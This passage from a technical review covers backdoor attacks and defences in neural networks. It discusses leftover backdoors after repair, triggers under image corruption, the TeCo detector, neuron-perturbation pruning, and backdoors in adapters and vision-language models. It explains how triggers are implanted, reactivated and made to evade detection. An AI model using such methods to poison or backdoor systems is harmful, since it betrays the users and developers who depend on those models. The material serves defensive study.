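| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

They conclude that the defences disable the trigger but leave the backdoor in place.

### Whether the backdoor explains the success

A budget of 32/255 lets the attack move every colour value by an eighth of its range, four times the usual limit. Targeted attacks usually succeed on undefended clean networks with much less. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) lists one that succeeded every time on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8, presumably 8/255, and without access to the weights. (Abad and colleagues' appendix gives 8/255 as the guided attack's default budget, so they may have used that on the repaired models, but even this is often enough.)

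The experiment therefore needs a comparison with a clean model under the same attack, which Abad and colleagues don't report. They tested clean models only with the original triggers, which had almost no effect. If the guided attack succeeds on 99% of images for a clean ResNet-18 and on 63% to 87% for the repaired models, then the repaired models are harder to fool than a model that never had a backdoor.

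Alignment with the backdoor direction can't replace this control. The guided attack maximises alignment, so a high value afterwards is expected. PGD's perturbations also align with the direction, though less strongly. However, Abad and colleagues measure this just before the class scores, where the change of class alone can explain it. The direction is also harder to interpret after a repair, because the trigger no longer leads to the target class and the average shift it causes may not lead there either.

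Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, do include clean models. Their attacker knows the original trigger and looks for one small perturbation that makes it work again on a repaired model. The perturbation is the same for every image and changes no colour value by more than 5% of the range, or about 13/255. With full access to the model, the success rates were:

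| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |

The repaired models were easier to attack in every case, so part of the backdoor probably remained. But on CIFAR-10 most of the attack's success was possible without a backdoor. The 93.9% average also includes models repaired with two defences that left several of the original triggers working. Without those two defences, the average is 92.2%, and for models repaired with i-BAU, another defence, it is 84.8%, no higher than for clean models. Abad and colleagues fitted a perturbation to each image with more than twice this budget, so their attack would probably succeed even more often on clean networks than this one did.

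Zhu and colleagues also compared how the backdoor neurons responded to triggered images before and after repair, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the unrepaired model scores 1. Many repaired models scored high even though the trigger had almost stopped working, and higher scores usually went with more successful attacks.

### Backdoors that return after repair

Researchers can also look for a leftover backdoor by testing how quickly the model relearns it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned repaired CIFAR-10 models for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the false label. Across five defences and four backdoor attacks, the ASR rose from below 6% to between 55% and 100%. A clean model given the same training reached at most 8.1%, so the repaired models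 had kept something the clean model lacked.

The result depends on using very few poisoned images. Min and colleagues note that ten BadNets images, instead of the five they used, would have taught the backdoor to a clean model too. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, show that the difference between repaired and clean models can also disappear with slightly more training. They retrained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model, on five poisoned examples. After one epoch, most repaired adapters had an ASR above 90%, while the clean base model was still at 0%. After two epochs, the clean model had reached 100%.

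One repair that did hold in Min and colleagues' tests was fine-tuning the backdoored model on images with the attacker's real trigger and the correct labels. For models backdoored at poisoning rates of 5% or 10%, retraining the repaired model on poisoned images brought the ASR back to at most 4.9% on ResNet-18 and 6.3% on the larger ResNet-50. They attribute this to how far the repair moves the weights from the backdoored model's. They designed a defence that imitates this repair without knowing the trigger, and its ASR after retraining averaged under 5% on CIFAR-10. On vision transformers, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that this defence held against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware but not reliably against SIG.

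Min and colleagues also restored backdoors without changing the repaired model, by adding a perturbation of up to 16/255 to triggered images. Their first perturbations also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for fooling the model repaired with the real trigger, which they used as a substitute for a clean model. With this penalty, the perturbations raised the ASR on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models. A similar penalty in the feature-guided attack would help to exclude perturbations that don't depend on the backdoor.

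Abad and colleagues tested nearly the same repair with the real trigger. They found that guided perturbations often still worked afterwards and reached the opposite conclusion, that the backdoor survives. The two results are compatible if the repair removed the backdoor and the perturbations exploited the ordinary weakness of an undefended network. This seems the more likely explanation, but the studies used different networks, and no one has run both tests on the same repaired model.

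## Behaviour under natural corruptions and distribution shift

Researchers usually find alternative triggers with an optimiser, but fog, camera noise or heavy compression could produce one by chance. Corruptions could also reduce a backdoored model's accuracy more than a clean model's, or damage the attacker's own trigger.

### Accuracy on corrupted images without the trigger

*SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers in image classifiers, found that backdoored models were almost always less accurate than clean ones on uncorrupted images, but by less than one percentage point. Models with similar accuracy on uncorrupted images can still differ on noisy ones. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) presents an attack that has no trigger and is designed to create this difference. In one test, the poisoned and clean models were both 72% accurate on ordinary validation images. Gaussian noise cut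 the accuracy of a poisoned CIFAR-10 model to 45%, a larger drop than in the clean model.

Hardly any published work tests whether a backdoor has a similar side effect. Such a test would compare matched backdoored and clean models on CIFAR-10-C or on ImageNet-C, its counterpart for larger photographs. Most studies that report accuracy on corrupted images give it only for the backdoored models.

One example is Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*. They implanted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models and then retrained some of the layers on triggered images with correct labels, until the trigger worked less than 1% of the time. The backdoor was then dormant and could return when the owner fine-tuned the model. These are the dormant models' accuracies on JPEG-compressed images without the trigger:

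| Network | Backdoor | No compression | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 94.9% | 87.1% | 80.5% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-18 | SSBA | 94.5% | 87.0% | 79.4% | 73.2% |
| VGG16 | BadNets | 90.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| VGG16 | SSBA | 91.2% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | BadNets | 91.5% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 71.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SSBA | 91.0% | 83.3% | 76.4% | 71.6% |

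At the highest severity, the BadNets model did better than the SSBA model by 2.4 points on ResNet-18 and worse by 3.3 points on VGG16, so neither trigger is consistently more harmful. The architecture matters more, since VGG16 lost about 14 to 16 points between no compression and severity 5, while the other two networks lost 19 to 21.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) covers more kinds of corruption. It includes CIFAR-10 models with SIG, the sinusoidal ripple, and with LF, a smooth low-frequency pattern spread over the whole image. Their accuracy without the trigger was:

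| Backdoor | None | JPEG | Smoothing | Colour shift | Colour shrink | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF | 93.5% | 79.6% | 39.5% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 81.6% |
| SIG | 93.7% | 79.8% | 43.9% | 86.8% | 86.1% | 85.9% |

An affine change shifts, rotates, scales or skews the image. Smoothing does by far the most damage, but the comparison has no clean model, so there is no way to tell whether the backdoors contributed to the damage.

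A decisive experiment would train three groups of networks with the same architecture and schedule, using several random seeds for each group. The first group would train on clean data and the second on poisoned data. The third would train on the same images with the same triggers but correct labels, to separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of training on altered images. Every network would then classify all 75 versions of the CIFAR-10-C test set.

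*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) uses a suitable summary, the mean corruption error, which compares a model $f$ with a baseline $f_0$. If $E_{k,s}$ is the error rate under corruption $k$ at severity $s$, then over $K$ corruptions

$$\text{mCE}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)}.$$

When the backdoored model's corruption error is divided by the clean model's, a ratio of 1.1 means that the backdoored model makes 10% more errors on a typical corruption. The ratio also rises if the backdoored model is slightly worse on uncorrupted images, so papers need to report that difference too, along with the results for each corruption.

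### Accidental activation

A corruption that occasionally activates a backdoor may barely lower average accuracy. Suppose a clean model is 80% accurate on 10,000 foggy CIFAR-10 images and misclassifies 90 of the 9,000 non-airplanes as airplanes. In an otherwise identical model with a backdoor that targets the airplane class, the fog activates the backdoor on a random 1% of the non-airplanes, or 90 images. The clean model would classify about 72 of these correctly, so accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.3%, a drop easily mistaken for chance variation between training runs. But the number of non-airplanes classified as airplanes roughly doubles, from 90 to about 179.

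In general, let $q$ be the share of non-target images that the model already assigns to the target class, and $a$ the rate of accidental activation. The share then becomes

$$q+a(1-q).$$

Accidental activations are easier to see when $q$ is smaller. On CIFAR-100, with the same 80% accuracy and errors spread evenly, only about 20 of the 9,900 images from other classes would be misclassified as the target class. If the backdoor activates accidentally on 1% of those 9,900 images, the number rises to about 119, while accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. The model recognises 80 of the target class's 100 test images, so the share of its target-class predictions that are correct falls from 80% to 40%.

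A count of accidental backdoor activations needs a clean baseline, because some corruptions push even a clean network's errors into one class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that Gaussian noise made a clean ResNet-56 misclassify many CIFAR-10 images as class 7, which is frog in the paper's numbering. If an attacker had chosen frog as the target class, these errors would look just like accidental activations.

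Some corruptions resemble known triggers. Snow adds white specks to an image, and one could land where the white patch of a BadNets trigger would go. Elastic distortion resembles the WaNet warp, and fog resembles a trigger image blended faintly into the input. Accidental activations could expose a backdoor, so attackers have reason to prevent them. For example, WaNet's training on randomly warped images should make elastic distortion less likely to activate its backdoor. Nobody seems to have published how often accidental activations happen on CIFAR-10-C.

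Ordinary objects can activate a backdoor if the attacker designs it that way. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker changes only training labels and uses a feature that some images already have as the trigger. Unaltered test images with that feature activated the backdoor 61% of the time on MNIST, and 90% and 63% of the time in two CIFAR-10 networks, compared with about 10% at the start of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, describe a backdoor that activates when a person and an umbrella appear together, so anyone with an umbrella can trigger it unknowingly.

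### Which corruptions destroy which triggers

A corruption disables a trigger if it removes the pattern the network learned. Blur spreads a 3-by-3-pixel patch into its surroundings but barely changes a smooth pattern that covers the whole image. Moderate noise should hide BPP's trigger, which changes each colour value by only a few steps, but would leave a bright white patch on a dark background easy to see. A change in brightness doesn't move pixels, so it should have little effect on a trigger that warps the image.

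The LF and SIG models give some measurements. These are their attack success rates when the triggered images are corrupted:

| Backdoor | None | JPEG | Smoothing | Colour shift | Colour shrink | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF | 86.1% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 89.5% |
| SIG | 80.4% | 89.8% | 70.1% | 74.3% | 66.0% | 60.0% |

Smoothing cut the LF model's accuracy on ordinary images by more than half but did not weaken its trigger. Smoothing removes fine detail, which the network needs to recognise a cat but not to detect a low-frequency pattern. SIG was weakened most by affine changes, which can alter the spacing and direction of its ripple.

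JPEG compression made SIG more effective, although it cannot have made the trigger's ripple clearer. Compression probably weakened the evidence for the true class, so the trigger could outweigh it more easily. Some of the increase may also come from compressed images that the model would assign to the target class even without the trigger. Counting them requires testing the model on the same compressed images without the ripple.

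### The TeCo test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used this unevenness to build a detector called TeCo, described in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. It examines inputs one at a time while the model is in use, and needs only the predicted class, not the weights, probabilities or training data.

They began by corrupting whole test sets and measuring the accuracy on clean images and the ASR on triggered ones, separately for each corruption and severity. The corruptions were the same 15 kinds as in CIFAR-10-C:

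- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather and light: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

As severity increased, accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate under most corruptions. The attack success rate varied much more, staying high under some corruptions and collapsing under others.

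To apply this to a single image $x$, TeCo increases the severity of each corruption until the predicted class changes. If $D_k^n(x)$ is the image under corruption $k$ at severity $n$, the recorded severity is

$$s_k(x)=\min\{n: f(D_k^n(x))\neq f(x)\}.$$

If the prediction stays the same at all five severities, $s_k$ is 6. The score is the standard deviation of $s_1,\dots,s_{15}$, and TeCo flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

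An invented example with five corruptions shows the effect:

| Image | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Pixelation | JPEG | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Triggered | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2.2 |

A threshold of 1 separates the triggered image from the clean one. TeCo detects the triggered image because blur and pixelation change its predicted class at low severity, while noise, fog and compression never do. TeCo would miss a trigger that survived every corruption, or one that failed at the lowest severity of every corruption, because both would score 0.

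Liu and colleagues tested TeCo against seven attacks on five image datasets, with two network designs per dataset and a poisoning rate of 10%. The average AUC, the probability that a triggered image scores higher than a clean one, was 0.94. Averages for individual attacks ranged from 0.91 for BadNets to 0.97 for LIRA, which learns a faint trigger for each image. The lowest single result was 0.68, for BadNets on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. With a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo correctly classified about 79% of images as triggered or clean.

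The score depends heavily on the choice of corruptions, and noise supplies much of the contrast it is based on. With noise alone, the AUC was 0.78, and with the digital corruptions alone it was 0.54, close to guessing. Leaving noise out of the full set reduced the AUC from 0.945 to 0.771, but it stayed above 0.92 when any other group was left out.

The AUC fell to 0.77 against all-to-all attacks on traffic signs. In these attacks, the network has to recognise both the object and the trigger to pick the wrong class. A corruption that hides the object therefore also changes the prediction for a triggered image, which probably makes triggered images behave more like clean ones.

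### Why clean images look consistent

Liu and colleagues attribute this result to the two goals of backdoor training, which are to classify clean images correctly and to assign triggered images to the target class. For the second goal, the network learns to rely on a simple pattern, which a given corruption either damages or leaves intact. A clean image contains many kinds of texture and structure, so no single corruption removes all the evidence for its class.

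To check this, they trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models with a penalty for responding differently to corruption on clean and triggered images. For BadNets, the strongest penalty reduced TeCo's AUC from 0.91 to 0.58 but also cut clean accuracy from 92% to 51%. They conclude that existing triggers can hardly avoid the pattern, but their SSBA result gives this less support. With the weakest penalty, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while accuracy fell only from 93% to 90% and the ASR from 97% to 92%. The same attack failed to evade TeCo on CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, where the AUC stayed at 0.91.

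Clean images also respond less consistently across corruptions than the explanation suggests. The clean ResNet-56 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* was 92% accurate under brightness changes and 42% under Gaussian noise. The LF model was 40% accurate under smoothing and 86% under one of the colour changes. At best, clean images respond more evenly than triggered ones, by an amount that depends on the corruptions chosen.

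A side result from TeCo suggests that the backdoor itself might affect a model's behaviour on clean images. When Liu and colleagues applied a threshold from backdoored models to a clean traffic-sign classifier, it flagged about 55% of clean images. In backdoored traffic-sign models of a different design, the false alarm rate averaged only 9%. They propose using this difference to check models for backdoors, since many false alarms would suggest that a model has none.

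If the difference is real, implanting a backdoor makes a network respond more uniformly to corruptions of ordinary images, and nobody has explained why. But the difference may only show that a threshold tuned on one network does not suit another. Running TeCo on several clean and backdoored networks of the same design would distinguish these possibilities, and would add little work to the experiment on CIFAR-10-C.

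### Newer attacks and other kinds of model

TeCo had much weaker results in later studies that used it as a baseline for their own detectors. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to object detectors, which locate and label many objects in one image. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on attacks aimed at vision transformers. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to speech, using five audio corruptions at five severities.

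| Test | Average AUC of TeCo |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, seven attacks (Liu and colleagues) | 0.94 |
| Object detectors, seven attacks (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.55–0.60 |
| Vision transformer, BadViT (Huang and colleagues) | 0.63 |
| Vision transformer, TrojViT (Huang and colleagues) | 0.51 |
| CLIP, BadCLIP (Huang and colleagues) | 0.89 |
| Speaker recognition, seven attacks (Wang and colleagues) | 0.23 |

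The three attacks tested by Huang and colleagues all optimise their patches against the model, unlike BadNets, which uses a fixed square. An optimised patch may still work under nearly all the corruptions or under almost none, and either would remove the contrast TeCo relies on. The results do not show which happened. For BadCLIP, TeCo detected 99% of triggered images but also flagged 40% of clean ones. TeCo cannot be used on captioning models, because a caption has no fixed class that could change. It is also slow, at 1.8 to 4.3 seconds per image, because each image may need 75 corrupted copies.

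Zhang and colleagues argue that, for object detectors, corrupting every pixel alike ignores the difference between objects and their background, so their method blends in new backgrounds instead. When a trigger makes a false object appear, the detector's confidence in that object stays almost the same on every background, while its confidence in real objects varies.

The pattern reversed for speech, where clean recordings usually had more uneven scores than triggered ones (AUC 0.23). Wang and colleagues explain that the corruptions damaged ordinary speech more than the triggers. Only an ultrasonic tone followed the pattern seen in images, with an AUC of 0.85. A defender who knew about the reversal could flag recordings with more even scores instead, but would then miss the ultrasonic trigger.

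Their own detector looks for both kinds of anomaly. It mixes in other people's speech, which should change the model's prediction unless a strong trigger is present. Separately, it adds mild noise, echo or filtering, which should leave the prediction unchanged unless it depends on a fragile trigger. Trained only on clean recordings, the detector averaged an AUC of 0.98. In both images and sound, triggered inputs seem to respond abnormally to corruption, with predictions that change too little or too much depending on the trigger and the corruptions.

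### Triggers in a new domain

A model may also be used on images that differ in kind from its training images. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trigger learned in one style works in another in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*. They used OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. They redrew the training images in an expressionist or a realist style with an image generator, and poisoned 5% of them so that the trigger would make the model answer "banana". The test images were ordinary photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset.

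| Trigger | ASR after expressionist training | ASR after realist training |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| DualKey | 97.4% | 39.9% |
| LF | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Input-Aware | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| BadNets | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| WaNet | 0.8% | 0.9% |

DualKey optimises its image trigger using the victim model's gradients. Some of these attacks were weak even without a change of style. The ratios that Liang and colleagues report imply that Input-Aware's original ASR was only about 54%. Initial weakness doesn't explain BadNets' poor result under a change of style, since its original ASR was about 96%.

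They conclude that a trigger carries over best if it is distinctive and independent of the particular images or model. The BadNets trigger fits that description as well as Blend's does, yet it did not carry over. They attribute this to the network not learning to separate the patch from the style around it. When they mixed original images into the redrawn ones, BadNets worked well even with 90% of the images redrawn. A small share of original images was apparently enough for the network to learn that the patch matters in any style.

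More varied training data had a similar effect. On a mixture of 350,000 examples from several sources, BadNets, Blend and LF reached success rates of up to 97% with only 0.2% of the data poisoned. The failures in the table therefore apply more to attackers whose data come from a single unusual style than to large models trained on mixed data. The results also depend on the model. On BLIP-2, another vision-language model, BadNets kept 94% of its original success rate with one style and 1% with the other.

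Backdoored models trained on images redrawn in a different style still produced usable captions. Their COCO score, which measures agreement with human captions, was about 83, compared with about 87 for backdoored models trained on the original images. It is unclear whether the backdoor contributed to that loss, because the comparison doesn't include a clean model trained on the same redrawn images.

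A change of domain can reactivate a backdoor. Shin and Park fine-tuned a VGG16 model that contained a dormant SSBA backdoor. Fine-tuning on ordinary images raised the backdoor's ASR to 49%, while fine-tuning on JPEG-compressed images raised it to between 98% and 99%. However, the BadNets backdoor in EfficientNet returned more weakly after fine-tuning on compressed images than on ordinary ones.

### Cameras, loudspeakers and rooms

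A trigger used in the physical world has to survive several changes at once. Wang and colleagues played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and re-recorded them on three phones. The triggers were a steady tone, an environmental sound and a room echo. In the speaker-recognition test, all 90 recordings still activated their backdoors. The echo's success is surprising because Wang and colleagues describe it as a trigger that stops working when the acoustics change. Testing in one meeting room is not enough to establish how fragile it is.

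Affine changes and colour shifts to an image roughly simulate a different camera angle and different lighting. The LF trigger's success rate was 89.5% under affine changes and 78.2% under the colour shift, while SIG's was 60.0% and 74.3%. A real photograph would combine these changes with blur, noise and compression, and a trigger that works under each one separately may not work under all of them together. A backdoor triggered by an umbrella should be less sensitive to such changes, because the network has already learned to recognise umbrellas from many angles and in different light.

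## How backdoor neurons respond to small changes in the weights

Corruptions and adversarial perturbations change the image, but an experimenter can instead keep the images clean and slightly change the network's weights. If a small change makes the neurons that detect the trigger fire on clean images, the network will assign those images to the target class even though they don't contain the trigger.

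Removing a backdoor neuron weakens the backdoor much more than it lowers ordinary accuracy. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here usually means a whole filter, which produces one channel of activations. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed single filters from ResNet-18 networks with six different backdoors and measured how much the loss rose on clean and on triggered images. Removing many of the filters affected only one of the two losses, but removing some affected both and so lowers ordinary accuracy too. Similarly, deleting the backdoor direction from some vision transformers destroyed much of their ability to recognise the target class.

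### Perturbing neurons instead of pixels

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiply each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1. Write $h^{(l-1)}$ for the outputs of the previous layer. The perturbed output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$, with weights $w$ and bias $b$, is

$$h_k^{(l)}=\sigma\Big((1+\delta_k^{(l)})\,w_k^{(l)\top}h^{(l-1)}+(1+\xi_k^{(l)})\,b_k^{(l)}\Big).$$

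The function $\sigma$ typically replaces negative values with zero. All the weights of a neuron share one factor, so a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights has only 4,810 neurons to perturb. PGD then looks for the perturbation that most increases the average loss on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplying each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor. The budget $\varepsilon$ is relative, so $\varepsilon = 0.4$ allows a change of up to 40%.

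In an invented network with two neurons, the cat score equals the output of neuron A, and the airplane score is four times the output of neuron B, a backdoor neuron. On a clean picture of a cat, A receives a weighted input of 2.0 and has a bias of 0.5, while B receives 1.0 and has a bias of −1.0. The most damaging perturbation shrinks both of A's terms, enlarges B's weights and shrinks its negative bias:

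| Budget | Output of A | Output of B | Cat score | Airplane score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The prediction changes to airplane at a budget of about 0.24. If B's output counted only once towards the airplane score, as it might in a clean network, the prediction would change at a budget of about 0.56. The trigger also activates B, but by changing the network's input. If the trigger raises B's weighted input to 5.0, B's output is 4.0 and the airplane score is 16.

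The example also shows how the test could miss a backdoor. With a bias of −3.0, B would not fire at a budget of 0.4, because 1.4 − 1.8 is negative, but the trigger would still give airplane a score of 8. The perturbation can only activate backdoor neurons that clean images already bring close to firing.

### Errors without a trigger

Wu and Wang perturbed three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. Both backdoors had airplane as the target class. At the same perturbation budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to airplane, although no image carried a trigger.

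The clean network's errors also favoured one class, cat, though less strongly. A likely reason is that a change in the weights affects every image at once, and pushing them all towards one class raises the average loss efficiently. A defender therefore can't treat a favoured class as proof of a backdoor. The networks differ in how small a budget produces the errors and how many of the errors go to one class.

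Poisoning also makes the target class larger, which could explain the result even without a backdoor. The BadNets attack relabelled 5% of the images from the other nine classes as airplanes, so the training set had 7,250 images labelled airplane and 4,750 for each other class. A network trained on this imbalanced set might favour airplane whenever something disturbs it.

To test this, Wu and Wang replaced the relabelled images with 2,250 extra images of actual airplanes and trained another clean network. Its error rate under neuron perturbation was almost the same as the original clean network's, and it classified far fewer images as airplanes than the BadNets network did. They also perturbed a network with a SIG backdoor, which keeps the original labels and leaves all the classes equal in size. Most of that network's errors were still predictions of the target class, so class imbalance cannot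 explain the effect.

These comparisons seem to use one trained network per condition, so they don't show how much clean networks vary. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) offers some support. Chai and Chen used class 8 as the target of a BadNets attack and found that, with enough clean images, neuron perturbations drew predictions to that class. Niu and colleagues, who perturbed the images instead, also found that the pattern followed the target class when they changed it.

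Weight changes made for ordinary purposes can activate a dormant backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) shows that compressing a network can do this.

### Pruning the sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang turned this sensitivity into a repair method called adversarial neuron pruning. Each neuron gets a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and the method solves

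$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst neuron perturbation. In the two-neuron example, setting B's mask to 0 gives B an input of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 under the same perturbation, so B stays inactive and the cat score does not change.

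All masks start at 1. In each round, the method draws a random perturbation, strengthens it with one gradient step and adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, it zeroes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. It does not retrain the remaining weights.

Wu and Wang tested six attacks on CIFAR-10: BadNets, Blend, SIG, another clean-label attack, and the all-to-one and all-to-all versions of Input-Aware. The averages over the six were:

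| Clean images available | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| 5,000 | 93.5% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 92.5% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 2.1% |

With 50 images, ordinary fine-tuning at the lower of two learning rates kept slightly more accuracy, 88.9%, but left an average ASR of 43.6%.

Pruning by masks without the perturbation term also disabled the BadNets trigger once it had removed more than 5% of the neurons, but accuracy clearly fell at that point too. The perturbation helps separate backdoor neurons from useful ones. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, removing two neurons from the second convolutional layer reduced the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and accuracy from 99.34% to 99.04%.

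The separation depends on the strength of the perturbation. These are the results for a Blend backdoor with 500 clean images:

| Budget | Gradient steps per round | Neurons pruned | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% |

With the strongest perturbation, the method pruned the most neurons but left much of the backdoor in place. Wu and Wang explain that under a large perturbation budget, ordinary neurons become sensitive too, so the method can no longer tell them from backdoor neurons. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the attack success rate to check the chosen budget. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known attack, and found that settings chosen on BadNets also worked on Blend.

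### Batch normalization and scarce data

Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images. This rescaling can cancel the perturbation. If a neuron's weights and bias both grow by 40%, its outputs and their mean and spread also grow by 40%, so the normalized output doesn't change. Wu and Wang therefore perturb and mask the scale and shift that batch normalization applies after this rescaling.

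This adjustment lowers accuracy in small networks. Chai and Chen point out that pruning at the batch-normalization step cuts off a whole channel, including any information the network needs to classify clean images. They tested a small VGG network with six convolutional layers and a BadNets backdoor. With 5,000 clean images, neuron pruning lowered the network's accuracy from 86.0% to 77.3%, whereas a ResNet-18 dropped only from 87.8% to 85.6%. With 50 images, the small network's accuracy fell to 49.8%.

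The signal is weaker when few clean images are available. When Chai and Chen used only ten, the perturbed ResNet-18 spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes. PGD can probably raise the loss on ten images in many ways that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

Their alternative, adversarial weight masking, gives every single weight its own mask and allows values between 0 and 1 in the repaired network. It also replaces the neuron perturbation with a search for one pattern $\Delta$ that fools the network on many images. With $\theta$ for all the weights, it solves

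$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha L(x;\,m\odot\theta)+\beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}L(x+\Delta;\,m\odot\theta)+\gamma\|m\|_1\Big].$$

The limit $\tau$ applies to the sum of all pixel changes, and the last term pushes masks towards zero. So the method returns to perturbing images and uses the result to decide which weights to reduce.

Chai and Chen tested both methods with one clean image per class on ResNet-18 networks with five different backdoors. Accuracy before repair was about 88%. Neuron pruning left an average accuracy of 61.9% and an ASR of 36.2%, while weight masking left 75.1% and 9.8%. Their ASR includes images that already belong to the target class, so they regard about 10% as complete removal. Wu and Wang exclude those images, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

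Much of the improvement came from masking single weights instead of whole neurons. When Chai and Chen made this change but kept the weight perturbation, the ASR fell in all six of their ten-image tests. For BadNets on ResNet-18, it fell from 34.4% to 10.2%, and accuracy rose from 53.3% to 73.3%. Replacing the weight perturbation with the pattern search then raised accuracy to 80.4% without lowering the ASR further. So even with ten images, perturbing the weights gave some useful information about the backdoor, but pruning whole neurons made little use of it.

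### Finding backdoor neurons without any images

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) looks for backdoor neurons using only the model's weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. A neuron that computes $3a+4b$ has a constant of 5, because moving $(a,b)$ by a distance of 1 changes the result by at most 5. A neuron that turns a small trigger into a strong signal should have a large constant.

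The exact constant of a channel deep in a network is hard to compute, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound. If $s(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch its input, then channel $k$ of layer $l$ has a constant of at most

$$\|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s(W^{(i)}).$$

The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the method can compare those channels using only each channel's own weights. On CIFAR-10, it prunes any channel whose value is more than three standard deviations above its layer's average. This took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

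Neuron perturbation measures how strongly the network's output depends on a neuron, while the Lipschitz bound measures how strongly the neuron can respond to the image. To check whether the bound relates to backdoors, Zheng and colleagues measured how much a BadNets trigger changed each channel's activation. Most channels with unusually large changes also had unusually large bounds.

Pruning these channels cut the attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81% and accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%, averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Results on Tiny-ImageNet were similar. But the best threshold depends on the architecture. For VGG-16 it was about nine standard deviations, which did not work on the other networks.

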